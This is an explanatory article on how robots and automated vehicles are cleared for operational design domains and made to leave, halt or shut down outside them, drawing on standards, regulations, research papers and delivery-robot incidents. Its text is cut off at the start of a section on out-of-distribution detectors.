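# Making robots stop, leave or shut down in environments they are not cleared for

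## What it means to clear a robot for an environment

Tests show that a robot is competent in conditions like those tested, but not how it will behave elsewhere, so makers and regulators clear robots for particular environments. A clearance is a recorded decision, by the maker or an authority, that a robot may operate under stated conditions. The robot should work only where its clearance holds, and should leave, halt or shut down if it is anywhere else. This principle applies to drones, ships and humanoids as well as cars, though most of the vocabulary comes from the rules for driverless cars.

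Take a delivery robot, a wheeled box about the size of a picnic cooler, whose maker has cleared it for dry pavements. On its way to a customer it comes to a street under several inches of water. All its parts work and it is exactly where its map puts it, but nobody has tested it in water. Robots on real streets do run into this. In February 2026 a bystander in West Hollywood filmed a robot from the company Coco Robotics struggling in a flooded street and trying to climb the kerb. It eventually backed up and reached the pavement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robot battles elements in West Hollywood* (2026). In Milton Keynes a robot from another company, Starship, stood still in front of a large pool and did not try to cross, as a local radio station reported in MKFM's *'Poor little robot can't swim'*. (Coco advertises its robots as "weather proof"; the dry-pavement limit belongs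 to the example.)

### The basic terms

A robot's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions its designers built it for. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Clearance is permission to operate, and it can be narrower than the ODD. A maker could design a robot for rain but, for the time being, clear it only for dry weather. In the example, the clearance and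 the ODD are the same.

An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions stop matching the stated ones. The delivery robot exits its ODD at the edge of the water. It could also exit while waiting outside a restaurant, if rain filled the gutter around it. Light can also change around a stationary robot, and Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle. A map of permitted streets therefore captures only part of an ODD. Under J3016, sudden bad weather or obscured lane lines may put a system briefly outside its stated conditions without amounting to an ODD exit. For anything more than such a brief departure, the standard calls for a fallback.

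The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC). J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movements that lead to it are called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Brettin and colleagues take this term from European rules and from ISO, the international standards organisation, rather than from J3016. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest kinds of MRM, braking in a straight line and stopping within the lane. The delivery robot might perform an MRM by reversing from the water's edge and parking against a wall.

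A safe state is different from an MRC. Brettin and colleagues define it, following a taxonomy by Stolte and others, as a state in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A robot standing in the middle of a flooded carriageway with its brakes on may have reached an MRC, but it is not in a safe state if it is still a serious hazard to a cyclist. Engineering alone cannot settle how much risk is unreasonable, and the law does not fully settle it either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that a UN regulation and a European one both define what makes a risk unreasonable without defining risk.

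### How minimal is a minimal risk condition?

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that J3016 gives no stable answer to whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached its MRC, because it lets the MRC vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure. Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* MRC is the state the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including those of its automated driving system. The *expected* MRC is the state it should reach given the constraints of its surroundings and of the vehicle, excluding those of the driving system.

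Smith's cases show when the attainable MRC and the expected MRC differ. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver of any kind could reach the hard shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same holds when a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, so that it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The expected MRC is still the shoulder, because the road is open and the wheels turn. The driving system has therefore failed to reach the expected MRC, though Smith adds that this failure may be forgivable.

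Without the distinction, the definition is circular. J3016 grades automation in levels. At level 3 a person must take over when the system cannot go on, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) unaided. If the MRC is whatever state a given system can manage, then any system that can stop reaches its MRC and counts as level 4, however poor its design. Similarly, a delivery robot with no rear sensors cannot safely back out of a puddle, and its maker could call stopping there the robot's MRC, although a better robot would have returned to the kerb. Smith concedes that the proposal has a drawback, since someone must decide where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins, and a brake actuator could belong to either.

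The word "minimal" is unhelpful because it sounds like a promise that no lower risk was available. Drafters have been moving away from that promise for some years. In 2020 a UN working group preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). BSI, the British standards body, referred in 2020 to a minimised likelihood of collision, but its *Minimal risk condition* (2023) refers only to reducing the risk. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". Amendments from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced a remaining "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

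The summaries give no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that "mitigated" is a weaker claim, meaning that the risk is lower than if the vehicle had carried on, though it may still be high. Other drafting papers fit this reading. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, and its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in a paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that a vehicle can achieve the condition in an "unsafe stop location", a phrase the regulation does not define. The new word is therefore more accurate, but it does not solve Smith's problem. Under the guidance proposal, the way a vehicle comes to a stop is also expected to vary with the system's capabilities, which is close to the attainable reading.

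### Leaving, halting and shutting down

"Stop" can mean several things to a robot at the edge of a flood, and they have different costs.

Leaving means moving back to conditions that the clearance covers. The delivery robot reverses onto dry pavement and looks for another street. It keeps all its functions, may still complete the delivery, and does not block anyone. But leaving offers less assurance than standing still, because the robot has to drive in or beside the conditions it is not cleared for, using wheels and sensors whose performance there nobody has measured. Leaving is most attractive when the robot has just come from somewhere dry and can retrace its path. Coco told the Los Angeles Times that its robots automatically reroute around standing water. If the water is rising, though, the path behind the robot may have flooded too.

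Halting means standing still with the systems running. The cameras, lights and radio link stay on, so a remote operator (a person at a distance who can advise the robot, authorise a movement or drive it) can look around and decide what to do. The robot can also set off again when conditions improve. While halted, it makes no progress on its trip, uses battery charge and takes up space. A less obvious drawback is that the robot can still move, and a passer-by who bends down to lift it out of the water can't tell whether it will. The UN drafters' mitigated risk condition is a halt in this sense, with the parking brake applied and perhaps the hazard lights flashing.

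Full shutdown cuts the robot's power. This is the surest way to keep the motors from starting, which matters if water has reached the electronics or the control software may be faulty. But the robot also loses its sensing, its lights and its link to the operator. It cannot move aside for an ambulance, and somebody has to fetch it. A wheeled robot stays where it is when it loses power, but a drone in flight falls.

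These responses can follow one another. For example, a robot might back out, halt on the pavement, and shut down when a technician arrives. None of them is safe everywhere, since a robot that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train.

### Faults, obstacles and unfamiliar things

That railway crossing is a real case, but it involved a component fault rather than an ODD exit. In January 2026 a Coco robot carrying an Uber Eats order in Miami suffered a hardware failure on the tracks, and a train destroyed it, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026). In a component fault, something inside the robot stops working. In an ODD exit, the surroundings stop matching the stated conditions. Either can happen without the other, and BSI lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the ODD as separate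 reasons for ending a trip. The difference matters because it determines what the robot can still do. A working robot at the edge of a flood can usually reverse, but the one in Miami could not get off the tracks.

An ordinary obstacle, such as a bin on the pavement, does not affect the robot's clearance. The designers provided for it, and the robot waits or drives round it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) treats obstacles, damage or misuse, and apparent exits from the ODD differently in automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at low speed. The car must stop before even the smallest vulnerable road user it can detect, and in the test it continues once the path is free. Recognised damage or misuse sends it directly to an MRC, which it may leave when a driver takes over manually. If it only appears to have left its ODD, for example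 because of a brief error in its position estimate, it may continue as soon as it confirms that it is inside.

A street crash can have causes in more than one category. Two delivery robots crashed in March 2026, and the accounts in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* point to failed sensors in one crash and to poor light and an operator's mistake in the other. A report form that allowed only one reason would omit either the environmental or the human cause of the latter crash.

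A robot can be inside its written ODD and still meet something its training data did not prepare it for. Burk Chun, a co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, described a robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of someone's pet baby goat (Fortune, 2025). Its sensors could identify a pedestrian, but its training data had not prepared it for goats. Engineers call sensor data unlike a model's training data an out-of-distribution input. Meeting a goat need not be an ODD exit, since a written domain may well allow for animals, and one of the published ODD schemes that Hawkins reviews has a separate category for them. A robot can also leave its ODD without its model detecting anything unusual, as when the model mistakes a sheet of still water for smooth grey pavement.

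### The argument for the principle

The case for making a robot stop outside its cleared conditions starts from the fact that tests support claims only about conditions like those tested. A thousand deliveries on dry pavement are evidence that the robot can make the next one on dry pavement, but they don't measure its grip on flooded pavement or how well its cameras handle reflections. Hawkins traces a robot's operating limits to how well it can perceive its surroundings and how reliably it can act in them, and flooding affects both. On this view, a maker has to demonstrate that the robot operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

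Performance elsewhere is therefore unknown, but not necessarily bad. The robot might cross the flood without difficulty. Two incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis, both described in Futurism's *Call of the Puddle*, show how hard it is to guess. In San Antonio, an empty taxi drove into floodwater at reduced speed, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, where it stayed for four days. In Austin, another stopped in the middle of a busy road because of a shallow puddle. The errors ran in opposite directions, so simply making the taxis more cautious, or less, would have made one of the errors worse. News stories like these can't establish how often such errors happen, but the argument depends only on the fact that nobody could have ruled them out beforehand.

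The people exposed to this uncertainty are mostly not the ones who gain from the delivery. CBS News reported that an ambulance collided with a delivery robot in Los Angeles. Neither the crew nor any patient had ordered the food. Pedestrians cannot avoid the robots by declining the service, as a customer can. Robots should not be stopped carelessly either, because a stationary robot can also endanger bystanders. The same report describes a West Hollywood resident with poor balance who could not get round a robot stuck on a steep hill.

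The conclusion is that when nobody knows how the robot will perform and a mistake would harm strangers, the robot should by default not act, and whoever wants it to carry on should have to show that it can. This is a judgement about the burden of proof, which test results cannot settle. Someone who counts only expected harm, and who expects the robot to cope, could accept the rest of the argument and still let the robot proceed. The conclusion also assumes that standing still is less dangerous than continuing. That is usually true of a slow robot on a pavement but much less reliably true of a car on a motorway, so the principle works as a default but would fail as an absolute rule.

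No two situations are identical. Every street differs from the test street in its cracks, shadows and passers-by, so a robot that stopped wherever conditions were new would never move. The limits of what a robot is cleared for need not be arbitrary, though, because they can depend on which differences affect how it operates. People who write ODDs make this judgement all the time. Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail only where it turns out to affect the vehicle, because a complete description would be too large to use. UN drafters face the same question when a maker wants to extend a system to a new area. Under a proposal of April 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the check would be for new behaviours, new traffic densities or new types of moving object. A street full of horses might therefore matter, but the shape of its cracks would not.

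A line can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful, as speed limits are. But the objection is partly right, because environments need to be similar in whatever affects the robot's performance, and its makers may not know what that is. Hawkins notes that none of the published ODD schemes is guaranteed to be complete. A robot can therefore operate within every listed condition and still fail because of one that nobody thought to list.

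The other objection is that a robot may do better than a person even in conditions it isn't cleared for. If the robot is kept in during a storm, someone may drive through the storm instead. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, makes a commercial version of this argument. The company's new model is fully submersible and can take snow tyres, and Rash wants it to deliver when the roads are unsafe or uncomfortable for human drivers, since "those are the exact times where everyone wants to order", as ArcaMax reported. The robot may be better than a driver in floods, but that is a forecast until tests in floods show it, and the maker can then extend the clearance. Being submersible also protects the robot more than it protects anyone else, since the driver of a van behind it on a flooded road may still not see it. And sometimes the alternative to a robot delivery is no delivery, which is safer than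 sending a robot or a driver.

The objection still holds where waiting is itself harmful, for example if the parcel is insulin and no courier can get through. In such cases, a fixed refusal could do more harm than it prevents. It seems better to give an operator the authority to grant a narrow exception, and a duty to record it, than to let the robot decide on the spot.

### Who gives the clearance

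In the example so far, the maker clears the robot, which is roughly what happens with many small robots. The maker knows the machine best and can revise the conditions within days. After the March crashes, Serve Robotics changed its software so that its robots slow down around bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab. But the maker also profits from wide conditions, and outsiders often see only advertising such as "weather proof", from which a city can't learn how many inches of water a robot can handle.

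An authority can grant the clearance instead. Under European type approval, a vehicle with automated driving functions must meet strict requirements before it is approved, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). For valet parking, the European Commission leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority, but the maker specifies the safety distance and the top speed, up to a legal limit of 30 km/h, so the maker still writes much of what the authority approves. The new UN regulation gives the maker an even larger role. It relies less on fixed tests than on the maker's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and on monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United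 Nations, 2026). An authority is independent and can refuse clearance, but it is slower and depends on the maker for most of its evidence.

A more radical proposal is that robots should certify themselves. *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation* (Robu, Flynn and Lane, 2018), a letter to *Nature*, concerns robots that inspect oil and gas equipment, survey subsea power networks or maintain nuclear reactors. Such robots can learn to adapt as they work, but one that learns a flawed model of its surroundings could damage the installation it is there to repair. The letter suggests that the robot collect data during its task and check them against its mission plan, with minimal input from human operators.

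This would catch things that no prior approval can. A delivery robot that compares its wheel slip with what its plan predicts could detect within a metre or two that the pavement is no longer dry, which a certificate issued months earlier could not show. Runtime checking is much weaker as a replacement for clearance. The comparison is only as good as the plan, and somebody has to decide in advance how much deviation is acceptable, which is itself a clearance decision. The check is also not independent if it interprets data using the robot's own model of the world, because an error in that model may then go undetected. Robu and colleagues call for advances in certification techniques alongside those in robotics, and note that regulators such as Lloyd's Register were only beginning to explore how to certify systems that learn.

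## Writing down where the robot may operate

A clearance needs written conditions that people can test and software can check. "Dry pavements in good weather" is too vague for an engineer to work out which tests to run or for a programmer to write a stopping rule. A specification therefore lists the attributes of the surroundings that affect the robot and gives, for each one, a limit, a way to measure it, and the robot's response when a measurement passes the limit.

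Suppose that the maker of the delivery robot has now tested it in light rain and wants to extend the clearance beyond dry pavements. The specification might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Condition | Limit | Sensor | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped pavements, and road crossings with signals | Satellite positioning, and cameras matched to the map | Return to the last mapped point; halt if the position is uncertain |
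| Surface | Paved, with standing water no deeper than 5 mm | Cameras, and a water contact behind the front wheels | Reverse along the same path |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm an hour | Rain gauge on the lid | Go to the nearest mapped shelter and halt |
| Light | At least 10 lux, roughly a well-lit street at night | Light meter | Slow down, go to the nearest lit stretch and halt |
| People | No more than ten within 5 m | Cameras and laser ranging | Slow to 2 km/h, then halt at the pavement's edge |
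| Connection | Reply from the operator's station within 250 ms | Test message every second | Start no crossing; halt at the next wide stretch |

Traffic has no row of its own because this robot meets it only at crossings, which the first row restricts. A car would need several rows for traffic.

The choice of sensor matters as much as the limit. The maker could save money by replacing the rain gauge with a weather service, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the service becomes safety-critical as soon as a vehicle relies on it. Its averages may also differ considerably from conditions at the vehicle. The writer can describe rain by its physical properties, as the table does, or by its effect, such as how far a camera can see. Connected Places Catapult, a British transport innovation centre, notes in *Design considerations for ODD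 ontology* (2020) that physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle. Effects are easier for non-experts to understand and easier to find in forecasts.

The limit on people is the weakest in the table. Catapult's document suggests that a "reasonable" ODD should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. A motorway system whose ODD excluded being overtaken would fail this test, since another driver may overtake at any time. The robot likewise cannot predict that forty people are about to leave a cinema. Its maker can keep it away from a stadium on match days, but everywhere else the robot must be safe in a sudden crowd for at least as long as it takes to stop.

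### Shared vocabularies

The writer can borrow categories from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), which sorts the attributes of an ODD into three branches. *Scenery elements* are fixed in place, and include zones, drivable areas, junctions and structures. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in the same location even when its state changes. *Environmental conditions* are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are other road users and the vehicle itself. In the robot's table, place and surface are scenery, people are dynamic elements, and the other three rows are environmental conditions.

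Each branch divides further, and naming a category includes everything beneath it, so "rain" includes cloudbursts. If the system can handle only light rain, which ISO puts at less than 2.5 mm an hour, the specification has to say "light rain". Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded. Limits can also involve time, such as allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute but leaves test procedures and monitoring requirements to others. When the system is about to leave its permitted conditions, it should move to a minimal risk condition, ask a user to take over, or switch to a degraded mode.

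ISO also distinguishes the ODD, which describes the system, from the *target operational domain*, which describes the place where somebody wants to use it. Comparing the two shows in advance where the system will fall short. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards body for automotive development tools, compares a vehicle's ODD with an imaginary city. The city has dense traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle drives at up to 50 km/h in sun or rain and can handle medium traffic without cyclists. Its lower top speed is not a problem as long as it can cope with others doing 60. The traffic density, cyclists, fog and snow are all gaps, so it may not drive itself there. The format that grew out of this work, OpenODD, reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Developers can use it to write inclusion and exclusion rules in a machine-readable text file or spreadsheet, according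 to ASAM (2025).

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) is a list of variables with agreed definitions that manufacturers can use to explain an ODD to public agencies and the public. The consortium wrote it for managed fleets of level 4 vehicles rather than privately owned cars. Shared definitions should prevent two companies from meaning different things by the same word, but each company still has to find its own limits by testing. Makers of pavement robots also have to add attributes, such as kerb height, to lists written for roads. ISO allows this if the additions do not conflict with the existing attributes.

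### Conditions that nobody listed

Every list leaves something out, so the writer has to decide in advance how to treat whatever is missing. A *permissive* list names what is forbidden and allows everything else. A *restrictive* list names what is allowed and forbids everything else. The words are easy to confuse, because "motorways only" sounds like a permission but is a restrictive rule. (Catapult's own document slips here, giving "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language.)

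A robot could satisfy all six rows of the table and still drive into wet concrete. This could happen if workers had just relaid a stretch of pavement and their barrier had blown over. On a bright, dry, quiet afternoon with a good connection, the robot would be within its mapped area, the surface would look paved, and there would be no standing water.

Connected Places Catapult sets out how each kind of list would classify this:

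| Is the condition listed? | Restrictive list | Permissive list |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No, but the vocabulary has a word for it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No, and the vocabulary has no word for it | Forbidden | Undefined |

If nobody thought of wet concrete, a permissive list leaves its status open, and the maker and the city can argue about it afterwards. A restrictive list that allowed only slabs, asphalt and set concrete would exclude it. ASAM recommends the restrictive setting as the overall default but allows exceptions in individual statements. This fits the burden of proof described earlier, since whoever wants the robot to operate on a surface has to name that surface.

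However, a restrictive list does not make the robot stop. The sensors in the table measure water, not hardness, so the robot would have driven into the concrete under either list. The list establishes only that the robot should not have been there and what it must do if it detects something it cannot classify. How it might detect such a thing is a separate problem. Catapult proposes adding an "other" item at each level of the vocabulary so that the writer can explicitly exclude unnamed surfaces. The software can then assign any surface that matches none of the known types to that item.

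Restrictive lists can also go wrong when the vocabulary changes. Suppose a new edition adds a term for tactile paving, the bumpy slabs that guide blind pedestrians. An old restrictive list doesn't include the term, so it now forbids a surface that the robot crosses every day. If the maker uses the list to select test scenarios, every scenario with tactile paving drops out. An old permissive list would allow the new item, even if nobody had designed for it. Catapult's remedy is to tie each specification to one version of the vocabulary and to have a tool flag any change of meaning when someone converts the specification.

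### Combinations of conditions

On a November afternoon, light rain is falling at 1 mm an hour while the sun is low. The rain is within its limit, and the light level is far above 10 lux. But the sun reflects off the wet slabs into the robot's cameras, which can no longer pick out the kerb. If the maker tested rain only under cloud and low sun only on dry days, it has no evidence of how the robot performs in rain and low sun together.

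Setting a separate limit for each attribute permits every combination of values within those limits. Combinations in which several attributes approach their limits at once are usually the hardest conditions and the rarest in testing.

The remedy is to make one limit depend on another. In ISO's example, a system may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. In one of Catapult's, a vehicle cannot use roads with pedestrians or cyclists at night unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or there is street lighting. The delivery robot's maker could forbid crossings when the ground is wet and the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. This rule would be reasonable in Catapult's sense, because the robot can calculate the sun's height before it sets off.

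Nobody can write such a rule for every combination of conditions. Six conditions make only 15 pairs, which a few engineers could discuss in an afternoon, but with three levels for each condition there are 729 combinations, and a car faces far more than six conditions. Every extra rule also makes the specification harder for a regulator to understand. Software can misapply the rules too. Catapult describes a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts, and a test in which it turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout. A simple search finds both "right turn" and "roundabout" in the test and wrongly discards it.

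In a system described by the NDS Association, which publishes a map standard, a server weighs the relevant attributes and marks each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED. This keeps the vehicle simpler because it only has to look up the result, but the result is no more current than the server's last update.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Engineers who write combination rules from experience will miss some. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from records of operation instead. Each record is a point in a space with one axis per attribute. For the delivery robot, a point might stand for 1 mm of rain an hour, 400 lux and three people nearby. The method places a bell-shaped curve on each point, with a value of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. For any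 new condition *x*, it combines the values of all *N* curves into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The curves are wide enough to bridge the gaps between records that lie close together, but narrow around isolated records, so one unusual trip brings few nearby conditions into the ODD. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the records and choose a value that should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. They can also supply examples known to be outside the ODD, and the method narrows the most influential curves until the affinity at each example falls below a cap. If no trip ever combined rain with low sun, that combination would stay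 outside the ODD without anyone writing a rule to exclude it.

The main experiment used two early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs were known, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The team built the boundaries from 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively and checked them against a million test conditions. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. Had it accepted every condition, the figure would have been 79% for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those recorded, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either.

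In another test, the team cut a region out of the vertical ODD. A convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the missing region. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the team supplied examples from the region.

These errors are mostly cautious, which suits a robot that should operate only where there is evidence about how it behaves. A larger problem is that the method finds where a system has operated, which may not be where it operates safely. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay inside the boundary if they appear in the records. For example, if a delivery robot skidded on wet leaves every autumn without hitting anyone, its ODD would still include wet leaves. The test conditions also came from the same sources as the records, so the results give little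 evidence about surroundings that have changed since. When data are sparse, the boundary can also be sensitive to the settings. In a synthetic test with five attributes and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true ODD was at most 3% with the default curve widths, but up to 59% with narrower ones. The team offers the method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems right given these results.

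### Smaller domains inside the ODD

A robot's limits may need to change during a trip, for instance if a part breaks. Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes that an automated vehicle carry a working copy of its ODD and modify it after a fault to match its remaining capabilities. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can still drive in part of its ODD and may complete its trip.

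If the delivery robot's laser failed and its cameras could see reliably for only 4 m, it could continue along quiet pavements but not start crossing a road. If the laser failed halfway across a road, the robot would be outside its reduced ODD although nothing around it had changed, so the designers need a response for that case too. Colwell implemented the idea on the university's research vehicle as a proof of concept. The idea depends on the vehicle diagnosing its own faults correctly and someone having worked out beforehand which capabilities each condition requires.

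Koopman and colleagues divide the ODD for a different reason: a single limit for all conditions would have to be safe in the worst of them. Their example is the gap a car should leave behind another. The gap must cover the distance the follower travels while reacting, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car in front. Braking distance is roughly *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is the speed and *b* the deceleration, so it becomes very long when *b* is small. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), behind a car that can brake at up to 1 g, a follower that can brake at 0.6 g needs a gap of about 40 m. On ice, where it might manage only 0.05 g, it needs 695 m. With a single limit, the car would have to leave 695 m even on a dry summer day, which no one would tolerate.

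Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own range of conditions and its own limits. The car uses the short gap on dry, flat roads and switches to the long one when there may be ice, even before it has detected any, for example as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Engineers can refine the limits for common conditions and keep rough, cautious limits for rare ones. A maker could even start with one cautious set of limits for nearly all conditions, perhaps keeping the car below 20 km/h, and add faster micro-ODDs as it validates them. Under their proposal, if events force the car out of its ODD altogether, it enters a "defensive" region, where it usually stops.

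The guarantee holds only if the car has chosen the right micro-ODD. Engineers can prove that the gap is sufficient within each one, but a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will keep a gap proven only for wet asphalt. Koopman and colleagues therefore recommend separate micro-ODDs only where the vehicle can observe the difference, or estimate it with little uncertainty, and where the split would noticeably improve performance in common situations. By that test, a delivery robot that cannot tell damp slabs from wet ones would gain little from separate limits for them.

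### Clearing only places where the robot can stop

A specification can cover every condition of normal operation and still include a place where stopping would be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues examine this problem in cars that call a remote operator when they reach the edge of their ODD. In their main example, a car comes to a construction site that it cannot handle, and an operator drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car's own driving system would have to carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre in surroundings it was not designed for.

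They conclude that remote driving should have its own ODD, covering only situations where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. The vehicle needs a system that can perceive its surroundings and choose where to stop. Braking in a straight line would not be enough, because in earlier simulations some of the same researchers found a high probability that a following car would hit the vehicle from behind.

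For example, both the driving system and the operator might be able to handle a motorway at up to 80 km/h in dry weather. Only the operator can drive in rain, though the vehicle can still stop itself safely, and neither can handle snow. An authority could permit this vehicle in summer but not in winter. Other proposals restrict remote driving to roads with a good mobile signal, but a vehicle maker can't guarantee the signal because it doesn't control the network. Under Brettin and colleagues' proposal, losing the signal would interrupt the trip, but the vehicle could still stop itself safely.

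The drawback is that operators can no longer take over wherever the driving system cannot continue. The stopping system has to work in situations the driving system could not handle, and the researchers accept that it would itself be level 4 automation. Its task is smaller, though, since it only has to find a place to stop and get there. The researchers leave open exceptions for emergencies such as natural disasters, when driving without a fallback might prevent greater harm.

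The same reasoning applies to robots without remote drivers. Any robot can break down, so whoever clears a place should ask what would happen if the robot stopped there. They also have to consider how long the robot would be exposed and what could hit it, because ruling out every place where stopping is dangerous would keep the delivery robot off all road crossings. Suppose a crossing takes seven seconds and the robot's motors fail once in 1,000 hours. The chance of a breakdown during a crossing is then about two in a million, but a fleet making 20,000 crossings a day would still have a robot stranded in the road roughly once a month. A city might accept that risk at street crossings with signals and slow traffic, where drivers can usually see the robot and stop. The same failure rate would be much harder to justify on a railway crossing, because a train generally cannot stop in time.

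For every stretch, the maker could mark on the map the nearest place where the robot may halt, and leave out stretches with no such place within reach. How far away that place can be depends on the robot's speed and brakes. A drone's stopping place also has to lie beneath or close to the permitted flight volume.

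## Noticing that the environment is not cleared

A written limit on rain has no effect unless something on the robot measures the rain and reacts to the reading. This is the job of a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the robot is still within its stated conditions and working properly. Some monitors compare measurements with the listed limits, some look for sensor data unlike the training data, and some look for signs that the robot is about to fail at its task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors in roughly this way and tests one of each kind on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

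### Checking the listed conditions

In a direct check, the monitor takes a reading, confirms that the sensor works, compares the reading with the limit, and raises an alarm if the breach lasts longer than a set time. The delivery robot, for example, has a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour. If its gauge can be wrong by 0.3 mm either way, the alarm has to sound at 2.2 mm, because a reading of 2.3 mm could mean 2.6 mm. The maker might also have the monitor wait for 30 seconds of high readings, so that water dripping from a tree does not stop the robot. The robot will then stop too often in permitted rain because of the margin, and slightly too late in forbidden rain because of the wait. The monitor should also compare the gauge with another sensor, because a blocked gauge reads zero, as it would in dry weather.

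Position and speed are easier to measure than weather, but the measurements still have errors. Satellite positioning that is accurate to 3 m cannot show whether the robot is on a 2 m wide pavement or in the road beside it, so under the specification the robot also matches camera images to the map. Wheel sensors overstate the speed when the wheels spin on ice. Visibility is harder to measure, and a robot may have to estimate it from the greatest distance at which it can detect landmarks on its map.

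Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work out such limits for automated valet parking. They count rain as heavy at 7.7 mm an hour or more. They divide fog into five bands, from visibility above 1,610 m down to below 60 m, and call speeds under 31 km/h low and speeds of 60 km/h or more high. During operation, a Bayesian network, which models how causes change the probabilities of their effects, uses the readings to compute a confidence score for the software that detects pedestrians. The score can reflect combinations of conditions that separate limits would miss.

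They also used simulated drives to learn finer limits automatically, but two of the printed rules conflict. For certain values of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts any car above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another puts cars above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little or no rain. In those conditions, a car doing 60 km/h in dry weather is classed as both inside and outside the ODD, so a person should read such rules before a car relies on them.

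Direct checks are the easiest monitors to certify, since an engineer can read and test each rule. But they cover only conditions that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. In the landing experiment, the written ODD requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The images came with no record of the weather, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude (roll, pitch and yaw) and could not have raised an alarm about fog.

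### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector has the robot raise an alarm when a new input differs too much from a summary of the training data. Its designers make the summary and choose how much difference to allow, but they don't need a list of conditions.

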